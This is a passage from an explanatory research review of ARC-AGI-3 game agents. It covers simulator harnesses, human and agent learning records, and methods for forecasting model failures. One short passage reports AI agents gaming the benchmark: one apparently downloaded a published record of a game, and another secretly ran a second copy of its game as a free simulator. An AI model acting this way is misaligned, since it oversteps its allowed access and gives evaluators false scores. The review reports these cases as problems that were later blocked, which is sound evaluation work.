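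This doesn't explain the scores in the table. Automatic repair finished all eight levels of sk48, and its programs predicted 78% of level completions, compared with 20% under repair on request. The more likely problem is that it repaired too much. It made about 50,300 calls to the language model, nearly twice as many as repair on request, and five of its seven unfinished games ended because they reached the limit on calls. It also had a usable program before only 52% of its moves, compared with 84% under repair on request. The agent seems to have used many of its calls to correct details that it didn't need for the next decision.

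The low accuracy under repair on request may also be misleading. Those programs tried to predict nearly every cell, and a prediction counted as a failure if even one cell was wrong, perhaps in a counter. A program that gets the counter wrong on every move can still predict which way a block will slide.

The five-point difference is uncertain. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −6.7 to 16.4. The advantage of repair on request over direct reasoning is more certain, with an interval from 4.0 to 15.8. Each policy had only one run, so neither interval accounts for variation between runs.

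The source of that advantage is less clear. Under repair on request, the logs contained only 11 readable plans from the harness's planner, and the player didn't follow any of them to the end of a level. Only about 0.2% of the player's actions matched such a plan. These figures are lower bounds and exclude search code that the agent wrote itself. Even so, the player can't have gained much by planning inside the official simulator. Instead, writing the rules down precisely may have clarified them, or a second agent may have noticed things the first one missed.

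### The same comparison with stronger models

In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs for each combination of model and policy. They also improved the harness so the player could commit to several moves at once and stop if a prediction failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then both scored 100 on the public games with repair on request, and Opus 5 used 61% fewer actions than the human baselines.

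Every combination averaged at least 98.68, and the agents finished 1,196 of the 1,200 games. Direct reasoning could now solve nearly every game, so the policies could be distinguished only by their actions and cost. The table gives the averages for one pass through all 25 games.

| Model | Direct reasoning | Repair on request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 actions, $26 | 6,531 actions, $91 | 6,516 actions, $164 |
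| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 actions, $49 | 6,449 actions, $161 | 6,277 actions, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 actions, $142 | 8,247 actions, $134 | 7,050 actions, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 actions, $164 | 7,177 actions, $160 | 6,791 actions, $449 |

Comparing game by game, Lehmann and colleagues found that both kinds of repair saved the GPT-6.2 models about 4% to 6% of their actions. For the Claude models, only automatic repair clearly helped, saving Fable 5.2 about 14% of its actions and Opus 5.5 about 6% compared with direct reasoning.

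The model families differed because the GPT-6.2 models chose to build and use programs whenever they could, while the Claude models called the builder only once across the 12 runs in which they could decide. The first three policies were therefore practically the same for the Claude models, which explains why their results were too.

The agents also used their simulators far more than in the earlier study. Under automatic repair, between 42% and 79% of actions agreed with a plan from the harness's planner, up from 6%. The policies whose actions followed plans also needed fewer actions. That fits the idea that planning in the simulator saves moves, but the researchers didn't test whether blocking the use of plans would remove the saving.

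Automatic repair costs roughly 25 to 55 cents more than direct reasoning for each action it saves, depending on the model. In a grid game, a wasted move affects only the score, so direct reasoning is the better value. If each action were a laboratory experiment or a change to a live computer system, saving even 5% of the actions could easily justify the cost of the simulator.

Agents using direct reasoning could still model the game in other ways. They had a full record of their moves and could run Python, and the Claude models wrote their own search programs. They could also keep rules in their notes, as Astra did. The study therefore measures what a maintained and checked simulator adds for agents that may already be modelling the game. It can't show how well they would play without a model.

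### Memory, checking and simulation

The first study gives a rough idea of how much each part of the system matters. On the public games, Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 in ARC Prize's standard harness, 79.07 with Tycho's records and workspace but no required program, and 88.49 with repair on request. So about 74 of the 84 points gained came with Tycho's other features, before the official simulator was used. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't controlled.

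Other systems also did well without requiring agents to write a simulator. PRO-LONG, built by Alexis Fox and colleagues, saves every observation, action and outcome in a single file that the agent can search with code. It scored 94.6 with Claude Fable 5 on its first pass. According to Faisal, it won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for papers. Its agents sometimes wrote simulators anyway. This suggests that a complete record may be the more basic need, and that a capable agent can decide when to build a simulator from it.

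According to Lehmann and colleagues, Rodionov's later study separated the components more carefully by comparing four approaches: reasoning in text, a program the agent could organise freely, a program with scheduled simplification, and a program with fixed interfaces that a checker tested. The checked program performed best in all four matched settings but used the most resources. Just requiring the agent to maintain a program didn't consistently help.

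This doesn't necessarily contradict the first Tycho study, in which the policy with the most repair didn't win, because checking a program is different from repairing it whenever a check fails. An agent can learn from a failed check that its program gets a counter wrong, decide that the counter doesn't matter, and carry on. The choice of model may also have mattered, since Rodionov's checked version scored 98.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger than Opus 4.8 and may have made better use of the check results. Both studies are compatible with the view that a program is useful when the agent tests it and can judge which errors matter.

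Smaller systems provide similar evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, excluded rules, and reusable scripts. Recording the excluded rules should stop the agent from retrying a failed idea, which is easy to do once the original evidence is no longer in view. Running an openly available model on a single graphics card without internet access, the system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component.

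Extra components can also make an agent perform worse. In announcing its first milestone prizes, ARC Prize described a winning entry whose best run had all the optional components switched off.

### Which games, and whose skill

Nearly all the evidence about simulators comes from the 25 public games. Lehmann and colleagues used five of them to develop Tycho. All four models in the November study came out after the games did, so their training data may have included discussions or solutions. An agent can also look for solutions while it plays. In an early version of Rodionov's system, one agent appears to have downloaded a published record of a game. Another seems to have started a second copy of its game and used it as a free simulator. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the old results.

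Results on the other games are more reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% on the semi-private set, using an adapter that preserves the model's own work and contains nothing about particular games. Tufa Labs won the offline competition, which limited the hardware entrants could use, with a score of 72.56%. Nobody has yet published a comparison of Tycho's four policies on games its developers hadn't seen, and Lehmann and colleagues consider such a test the decisive next step.

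The games are also unusually easy to simulate. The same action in the same complete state always has the same result, and nothing changes while the agent thinks, so a single contradiction shows that a program is wrong. In the boat race, a strong crew sometimes loses, so one upset isn't enough reason to reject the model. A simulator for such situations would have to predict probabilities, and checking it would take many more observations. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that Astra's success on them isn't artificial general intelligence.

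Tycho's instructions also solve a small part of the relevance problem in advance by narrowing what the agent has to consider. They suggest that parts of the screen may show lives, timers, selected tools or progress, and the agent can assume that rules carry over between levels and that people can solve every level. None of this gives away the solution to a game. However, a person or agent in a truly unfamiliar situation may not know that they have a goal.

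Some published scores depend on choosing the better of two attempts. The Schema harness scored 98.98 by playing every game with Claude Opus 4.8, using the stronger Claude Fable 5 to replay those on which it scored below 80, and keeping the better result for each game. Keeping the better result similarly raised PRO-LONG's score from 94.6 to 97.4. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on any game, so its true average is 80. If it replays each game on which it scored 60 and keeps the better result, its reported average rises to 90 even though it plays no better. Tycho's scores involve no such selection. Entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* can follow different procedures, and ARC Prize leaves validation to the community.

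The hardest question is how to divide the credit between the model and its harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize originally tested models without custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. That is a good reason to exclude a harness designed for particular games, but a weaker reason to delete a model's reasoning after every move, since people keep their memories as they play. The adapter seems to be the fairer test of what a model can learn, and the standard harness seems to be the fairer test of how well it can use notes to pass on what it has learned.

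The division of credit between model and harness also changes as models improve. The choice of policy in Tycho changed the score by up to nine points with Opus 4.8, but by about one point with the November models. The cost of a perfect score on the public games fell from $2,986 with Opus 5 to about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol in less than four months, with almost the same number of actions. Lower prices, better reuse of earlier computation and the option of committing several moves at once all contributed, so the drop isn't due entirely to either the model or the harness.

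## Step-by-step records of people and AI agents learning the same games

A person and an AI agent can finish a level in the same number of moves after learning different things about it. A player who keeps pushing a block may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or sticking to a mistake. To tell which, researchers need a record of what players think as they play, as well as their moves.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) provides step-by-step records of people and AI agents playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Paid participants thought aloud as they played, and an on-screen message prompted anyone who fell silent for about ten seconds. The dataset holds 144 successful runs by 64 people, with nearly 137,000 actions matched to speech. The researchers also gathered 250 published runs by AI agents, 100 with minimal software around the model and 150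 with a fuller harness.

Two of the researchers listed 354 rules from the games' code (for example, clicking a green support removes it). Code added to each game logged when each rule first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol read people's transcripts and the agents' written reasoning, and marked when a player first recognised each rule. Players counted as recognising a rule if they stated it correctly or made a deliberate move whose result ruled out other explanations, but not if they reached the right result by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the purpose of each stretch of play and recorded errors. A wrong guess counted as a false belief only if the player had accepted it.

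### What people and agents did

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before they first operated | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Runs with a qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| False beliefs later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

The AI figures come from three harnesses running Claude and GPT models. The range in the top row covers five combinations of harness and model, and the other rows cover the 119 successful runs from those combinations.

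People and agents both used what they already knew. In the maze game tu93, one person identified a green square as the goal before action 14 and reached it only after action 23. Another player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Agents compared one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out.

A qualitative description explains roughly how something works and leaves out details such as timing or distance. One person playing tu93 said that an enemy followed the player's path, without mentioning how far behind it moved, and planned to lead it on a detour. An agent playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers and noted that it repeated every eight moves. The person's description resembles a construal, since it keeps only the details needed for the plan.

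People also seemed to explore more freely, though the difference may come from how the researchers divided up the play. Of the actions people took at least partly to learn something, 40.6% tested no particular idea, compared with 10.7% for the agents. About 49% of such actions in both groups tested an idea. The researchers put another 35.5% of the agents' actions in a mixed category, which was almost empty for people. If all of those actions included some free exploration, the agents' share of free exploration would be 46%.

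### Successful runs, speech and AI labels

The human runs come from people who finished, and many don't. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people in controlled tests completed 145 of 342 plays (42%), and only 2 of 14 on one game. Those tests had a different time limit, so the rate may not carry over, but the think-aloud study surely lost many players too, because it ended a session when someone gave up on a game or ran out of time. Players who never correct a false belief are less likely to finish, so the correction rate of 11 in 15 is probably too high for people in general. With only 15 cases, the true rate even among successful players could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

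The number of false beliefs is even harder to compare. The agents' records contain about five per run, and the people's contain about one in every ten runs. People can't be wrong fifty times less often, since they also made 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal. Agents state their beliefs in notes and code, where someone can check them, while a person may just say "oh" and change direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also affects the qualitative descriptions, because code needs exact numbers that people can leave out when they talk. The person who said that the enemy follows the player may have known how far behind it was.

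GPT-6 Astra's runs show how little a public record may reveal. Astra finished all 25 games with the provider adapter, which kept its private reasoning, but its public record showed recognition of only 41% of the rules. It finished 12 games with the standard harness, where its public record showed recognition of 78%.

In spot-checks, the researchers judged 30 of 30 triggers, 97 of 100 recognitions and 30 of 30 purposes to be correctly labelled. Even a 3% error rate matters for rare events, though. People recognised a rule early in 57 of 1,425 cases, and a 3% error rate would mean about 43 wrong labels across the 1,425. The spot-checks also covered only existing labels, so they couldn't measure how many recognitions GPT-5.6 Sol missed. The similarities in the table are therefore more believable than the exact percentages. The gap in qualitative descriptions may partly reflect the difference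 between talking and writing.

### Turning the key in LS20

Studying a single game closely avoids some of these problems, because the moves show what a player investigated. *Guessing Without Momentum*, by Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), who also built Tycho, does this for the game LS20. Their agent used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, small enough to run on one graphics card.

In LS20, the player walks to a goal that opens only if a key, shown in the corner of the screen, matches a picture at the goal. The key has a shape, a colour and one of four orientations. On level 1, the player only has to step once on a white plus to turn the key so that it matches, but the game includes no explanation of these rules.

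One person stepped on the plus, paused for 3.6 seconds, stepped off, and stepped on it again. This undid the match and used extra moves, but it let the player see again what the plus does. The model noticed a flash when the key matched and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened whether the plus was a collected item or a switch that turns the key, so this success did not test the model's theory. Several replies later, the model wrote that "the plus was NEVER collected".

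Across 18 human recordings, nine people turned the key again before going to the goal, eight of them as soon as they could. The model did so in one of its four plays, ten actions later. Aioanei and colleagues call the human pattern momentum in inquiry, in which a player keeps investigating an open question even when the goal is within reach. They suggest that a drive to understand causes it, but accept that the recordings can't establish a motive.

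The counts are only weak evidence of a difference between people and the model. Eleven of the human recordings come from an older version of the game, where the player starts in a different place, and seven of the nine people who turned the key again were playing that version. In the current version, only two of seven people turned it again, which is close to the model's one in four. The researchers say that four plays are too few to compare rates.

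Turning the key again isn't always a sign of curiosity, either. The same model stepped on the plus at least five times on level 1 in three of four other published plays. In two of those three, it had mistaken the match for the end of the level. Of six people whose steps the researchers counted, five stepped on the plus exactly once.

Level 3 gives better evidence of a difference between people and the model. It adds a tile that changes the key's colour. In all four published plays, the model correctly described this tile at the start, but in three it still walked to the goal with the key the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people whose recordings the researchers could replay stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile. The model had the relevant fact in its notes but didn't use it in its plan, much as the language models in the hidden-grid experiments often failed to use a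 layout they had encoded.

The model's calculations could be just as careless. In one play it printed 17 measurements of the bar that shows how many moves are left. Eight suggested that each move uses four cells, and three contradicted this. The model adopted the four-cell rule anyway. It planned a route of 45 actions, which by that rule would have left eight cells, but it ran out of moves at action 22.

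How often the model appears to skip a test depends on who is judging. Other AI models read 50 plays in which the model got stuck, and found that it stated a rule in all of them but properly tested the rule before relying on it in only 11. A second reading of 32 of these plays, with the same instructions, found a test in 21, while the earlier reading had found one in 8. Agreement between the two readings was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The think-aloud data may be unreliable for the same reason, since an AI model also judged what those players were trying to find out.

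### Starting again from a failed play

Finding a mistake in a record doesn't establish that it caused the failure or that the model can't do better. Aioanei and colleagues tested such conclusions by restoring a game and the model's conversation to a chosen moment and letting the model continue ten times. They then did the same with some added help and compared the results.

At four such moments, all from plays that had failed, the model finished the level without help in 19 of 40 continuations. These continuations had 50,000 or 60,000 tokens, while the original plays had already used between 82,000 and 127,000 on the level. A useless fix tried once from one of these points would therefore have looked successful about half the time. This also affects comparisons with people, because the think-aloud dataset has only one run per game for each AI configuration, and a striking mistake in one of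 those runs may be one the model would usually avoid.

Telling the model about something it had not seen did seem to help in one game, vc33. The model had clicked seven times in one go. A bar turned orange after the fourth click and grey again after the fifth, but the model saw only pictures from before the first click and after the last. When a message told it about the orange bar, it finished 17 of 20 continuations from that moment, compared with 9 of 20 without the message. However, the researchers had designed the message around this case. In three other games, the model finished 14 of 30 continuations both with and without such a message.

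Telling the model a fact it had missed helped more than telling it to be careful. After one copying error, about 1 in 16 replies took the right next step without help. None of 16 did with five sentences of advice to check its work, and 8 of 16 did with a note stating the missed fact. This improvement didn't carry over to whole games. The average score was 19.19 over 975 plays with a package of such notes and other aids, and 18.84 over 975 plays without it, a difference well within chance.

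### Training the model to check

If the model's problem is that it doesn't test its rules, training it to test them should help. The researchers took replies from earlier games, had the model rewrite them to include checks, and trained it on 736 of the rewrites. They then ran the original and the trained model on the same 30 new games with the same time limit.

| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
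| Replies defining a rule in code | 68 | 678 |
| Share of these that checked the rule against past moves | 18% | 82% |
| Typical length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The trained model checked far more and played much worse. Every training example contained a check, so the examples couldn't teach the model when checking is worth the time. Its replies also grew more than three times as long, which is a disadvantage under a time limit. The experiment had only one run per model and changed several habits at once, so it can't show that the checks themselves caused the worse play.

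The training also did not teach the model to do what the person in LS20 seemed to do. The model reported surprises much more often, but the share of its replies to them that compared possible explanations stayed low, rising from 5% to 7%. A model can check its rule against past moves without choosing a new move that would distinguish between two theories. On level 1 of LS20, the theory that the plus was collected fit the fact that the goal opened, so checking it against that fact would not have exposed the error, but stepping back onto the plus would have.

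As with Tycho's automatic repair, much of the extra work may have had no bearing on the next decision.

### Rebuilding mistakes as programs

Puzzles allow a different kind of comparison because everyone sees the same examples and gives one answer. LeGris and colleagues searched for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC grid puzzles. They also applied the search to two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort.

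In the table, "extra shortening" is how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than the programs the same search found for right answers. "Wrong feature" is the share of reconstructed errors in which the solver did the right kind of thing but based it on the wrong property. In one puzzle, for example, the odd shape out should turn red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, a rule that fits two of the three examples.

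| Solver | Accuracy | Extra shortening | Wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The shortening figure for people covers more puzzles than the figures for the models, so the comparison is rough. The three rows for GPT-OSS-120B are more informative because they come from one model. With less reasoning, its mistaken rules got simpler, and fewer of them fitted any of the examples. This supports the idea that limited resources lead a reasoner to settle for a simple rule, and it tests that idea better than the human data alone because the researchers themselves varied how much the model reasoned.

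The programs also provide some evidence of how people arrive at a wrong rule. When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, 41% of the time it fitted the first ones shown, and 17% of the time it fitted the last ones. People may stop checking once a rule has worked a couple of times. The pattern could also arise because puzzle designers put the easiest examples first, but then every solver should show it, and among the models only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort did.

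People and models made the same kinds of mistake, but how hard people found each puzzle was only loosely related to how hard the models found it (correlations of 0.30 to 0.34). Correlations between the model configurations were much higher, at 0.49 to 0.82. Models' mistaken programs contained extra arithmetic two or three times as often as people's did, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

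LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using only the reconstructed programs. The classifiers did moderately well for the two configurations that were less accurate than people, but did not reliably beat chance for the two that were more accurate. Stronger models' errors may be more like people's, or the classifiers' features, which are counts of the operations in each program, may be too crude to show the difference. AI models from one family also proposed and categorised all the programs. In a test with 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the right type for 76%.

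### Differences that fade in stronger models

Several differences between people and agents seem to depend on how capable the model is. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who learned simple video games in a brain scanner. On the levels they won, most models needed about as many steps as people to win for the first time. For a repeat win, people typically needed 32 steps and the models needed between 45 and 88, mainly because the models replayed their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one. The Qwen 3.5 models did this less as their size increased from 9 billion to 397 billion weights, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it.

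The models' internal encodings also predicted people's brain activity about ten times better than the encodings of game-playing networks trained from scratch. However, the model that best predicted brain activity was not the one that played most like a person, so predicting brain activity well is weak evidence that a model learns the way people do.

Failing to use feedback looks like another weakness of less capable models. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with odd hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*, such as an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In one run of a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept picking dishes by their position on the menu, whatever the king had refused. Kimi K3 used each refusal to decide which property of the food to test next. The more capable Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested the rules they had guessed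 and revised them after unexpected results.

Stronger models such as Opus 5 also sometimes settled early, repeating a strategy that partly worked. Li and colleagues found that the best human players tried more varied actions than the agents. The top human group, which the researchers chose for its peak scores, reached a higher peak than the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 compared with 80.1), but had a lower average over all attempts (53.5 compared with 61.0). Varied exploration may find better strategies but also produce more bad attempts. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly reports that only about 22% of exploratory steps were strategic when models had no examples to follow, and that models sometimes interpreted new evidence to fit a theory they already held.

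Large models have also acted on untested theories. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. ARC Prize found that this mistake led to a new wrong theory on the second level, where the run got stuck. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own tools for tu93, including a program that compared its predictions with what happened. With the provider adapter and without such tools, it used about half as many actions per level as the typical person, according to ARC Prize. A player that efficient can't be wasting many moves on false theories, though it may still hold some that don't affect its play.

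The small model's habits in LS20 are therefore poor evidence about AI agents in general. The agents' exact descriptions and less aimless exploration are harder to attribute to model size, because they appeared in runs by large Claude and GPT models. The think-aloud dataset could help with the open question about LS20, since it includes people thinking aloud as they play that game and records when the game's rules take effect. If players who step back onto the plus say they want to see what it does, that will be much stronger evidence for momentum in inquiry than a count of key turns.

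## Predicting where a model will succeed or fail outside its training data

A record of how a model went wrong in one game is most useful if it helps predict where the model will go wrong next. Most people make such predictions informally, by watching a model answer a few questions and then deciding what else to trust it with.

### Guessing from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people get from the observed answer to the new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic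 puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that were likely to produce a change. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their minds. Its AUC was 0.81, which means it had an 81% chance of ranking a random case in which people changed their minds above a random case in which they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT predicted that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

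People's expectations are therefore fairly regular, but language models often don't behave as people expect. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed at simple arithmetic. It also worked out which position Claire was playing at the end of a soccer match, but got a nearly identical question about Alice wrong.

A model can serve its users less well than another even though it answers more questions correctly. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. People who recognise the first model's limits use it only for arithmetic and always get the right answer. If they use the second model equally often for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

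To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence fitted eight of them. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is people's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A higher α represents a more cautious user, and α = 99 represents someone who uses the model only when at least 99% confident.

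| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, people can be overconfident about the most capable models. A model that gets more questions right gives people more reasons to trust it, including on questions it will get wrong.

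The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score gives nearly all its weight to the questions a model got wrong, so it mainly reflects how confident people were about those questions. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, and GPT-4's score was only about 0.01 below Alpaca's. The rescaling also removes most of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. Someone who requires 99% confidence wouldn't act on 60%. The confidence figures are also estimates from BERT, since nobody asked participants about these particular models.

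MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were much better at predicting other people's answers than language models' answers. This comparison comes from a small follow-up that used high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, with human answers from 15 people. When participants were more confident about a person, that person was more often right, but the relationship was less clear for language models. Rambachan suggested that people might improve with experience, and they have since had more than two years to gain it.

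*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard that people do. If an AI fails at a task people find easy, they take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general. This is often a mistake, because a task's difficulty for people is only loosely related to its difficulty for models. For example, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that the difficulty of exam questions for models correlated poorly with their difficulty for students.

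However, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, didn't find the effect on behaviour that this would suggest. They had 577 people use a diagram-drawing AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The two results are compatible, since people may use different standards to judge an AI's general ability and to decide whether to keep using it for diagrams.

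Experience may not correct these expectations quickly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Checking whether the model computes what it needs

Another way to try to predict which answers will be right is to look inside the model while it works on a question. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* does this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In one of the paper's five tasks, PriceTag, the model has to decide whether an item's price falls within a given range. It was right 96% of the time when the prices were in dollars and 91% when the researchers changed the currency symbol.

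The task depends on two facts: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers first located the part of the model's encodings that carries each fact by copying parts of one question's encodings into another's and checking that the answer changed as it should.

Their first forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, repeats this copying with the new question. Suppose the new question is whether a £9 item costs between £5 and £12. The researchers take an earlier question that the model answered correctly, such as whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $12, where the answer was no because the price was below the lower limit. They replace the "above the lower limit" part of that question's encoding with the same part from the £9 question. If the model has correctly worked out that £9 is above £5, its answer to the old question should change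 from no to yes. They repeat this with several old questions, testing both whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. The more often the expected answer appears, the more likely they consider the model to be right about the £9 item.

Value probing needs fewer resources. The researchers train a probe to read each fact's value (yes or no) from the same part of the encoding, then use the probe's certainty to predict whether the model will succeed. If the probe reads "above the lower limit" as "yes" with 98% certainty, the model is probably processing the question normally. At 55%, the encoding is close to the boundary between yes and no, and an error is more likely.

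The table compares the AUC of these methods with that of three others, the first two of which are probes trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers.

| Forecasting method | Dollars | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Right-or-wrong probe on the causal parts | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Right-or-wrong probe on the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
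| Model's confidence in the first words of its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The right-or-wrong probes did best on dollar questions and declined the most when the currency changed. This was true even of the probe on the causal parts, so probing those parts wasn't enough on this task. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones can use any difference between them, including one that exists only in dollar questions. Counterfactual simulation instead tests whether the encoding still plays its causal role.

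Counterfactual simulation gave the best forecasts in eight of ten altered versions of the five tasks. It was especially useful when the alteration lowered the model's accuracy more. In one task, the model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its own confidence predicted its mistakes nearly as well as the simulation did (AUC of 0.903 compared with 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.693, while the simulation's stayed at 0.931.

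The method's main limitation is that researchers have to know how the task is solved. For a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they could use only the format that all the questions share, and on the unaltered exam the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than the method (0.810 compared with 0.785). In a task where the model had to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, confidence in the answer words predicted better than the simulation when the researchers used longer passages from the books (0.931 compared with 0.860). Anyone who knows the two relevant facts in PriceTag can work out the answer without a model, whereas in a truly unfamiliar situation most of the problem is finding the relevant facts.

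The researchers also chose changes that shouldn't affect how a task is solved, and they didn't check whether the altered questions were rare in the model's training text. Their results show that the forecasts still hold after certain changes in form, but they don't show how well the forecasts would hold when a new cause enters the situation, as the old oar does in the boat race.

### Asking the model itself

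*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether language models have special knowledge of their own abilities by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions. When they saw only the questions, without the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and also at predicting Llama's. Their predictions therefore seem to depend on general signs of difficulty, with little or no special self-knowledge. A model's encodings may still contain information about its abilities that it can't report. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict success before a model starts its answer, and distinguishes difficulty for the model from difficulty for people.

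Forecasting what a model will do after further training is harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50 examples of one trait, such as cooperation, and measured how much 23 other traits changed. These traits are dispositions rather than skills, but both cases require predicting how training in one area will affect behaviour in another.

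One shortcut is to put examples in the prompt and see what changes, without training the model. In a test with eight examples, the correlation between these changes and those from real training was 0.67 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had only pretraining. For the instruction-tuned version, the kind people normally use, it was 0.16.

| What the forecast was based on | Correlation with the changes after training |
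|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| An instruction to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | 0.21–0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 |

The rows cover somewhat different sets of models and traits, so small differences between them don't mean much. Prompt examples may have failed because instruction-tuned models have a settled way of responding that eight examples hardly change, whereas base models tend to continue whatever pattern they see. Training changes the weights that produce the instruction-tuned model's way of responding.

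When asked directly, the models correctly predicted the direction of change in their own traits 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64% with its best instructions. Some of the changes would have surprised most people too. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although psychology suggests the opposite for people. The best forecast came from doing the same training on other models and measuring the changes, which is expensive but doesn't depend on intuition.

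Researchers can train a model to predict its own behaviour better, but the training may also change that behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a certain kind of false statement 30% of the time and learns to forecast 30%. If the training also raises the actual rate to 45%, the forecast is 15 percentage points too low. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that this kind of training improved models' forecasts but also shifted their behaviour. It argues that researchers should compare the forecasts with what the newly trained model does.

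Training a separate forecaster avoids this problem. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained one to predict how OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, would respond to changed questions and how consistent its responses would be across repeated runs. On numerical questions, which the researchers had left out of the training, the forecaster beat two leading models that had no such training. For entirely different datasets, the researchers trained it for up to about 600 more steps on the new data. This extra training is useful when examples of the new task are available, but in an unfamiliar situation they often aren't.

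### Errors that follow from a missing variable

Most of these forecasts don't explain why a model should fail on one question and not another, but a situation-model account does. If a language model's situation model leaves out a variable or has a rule wrong, the language model should fail on questions that depend on that variable or rule, whatever their subject, and do well on similar-sounding questions that don't.

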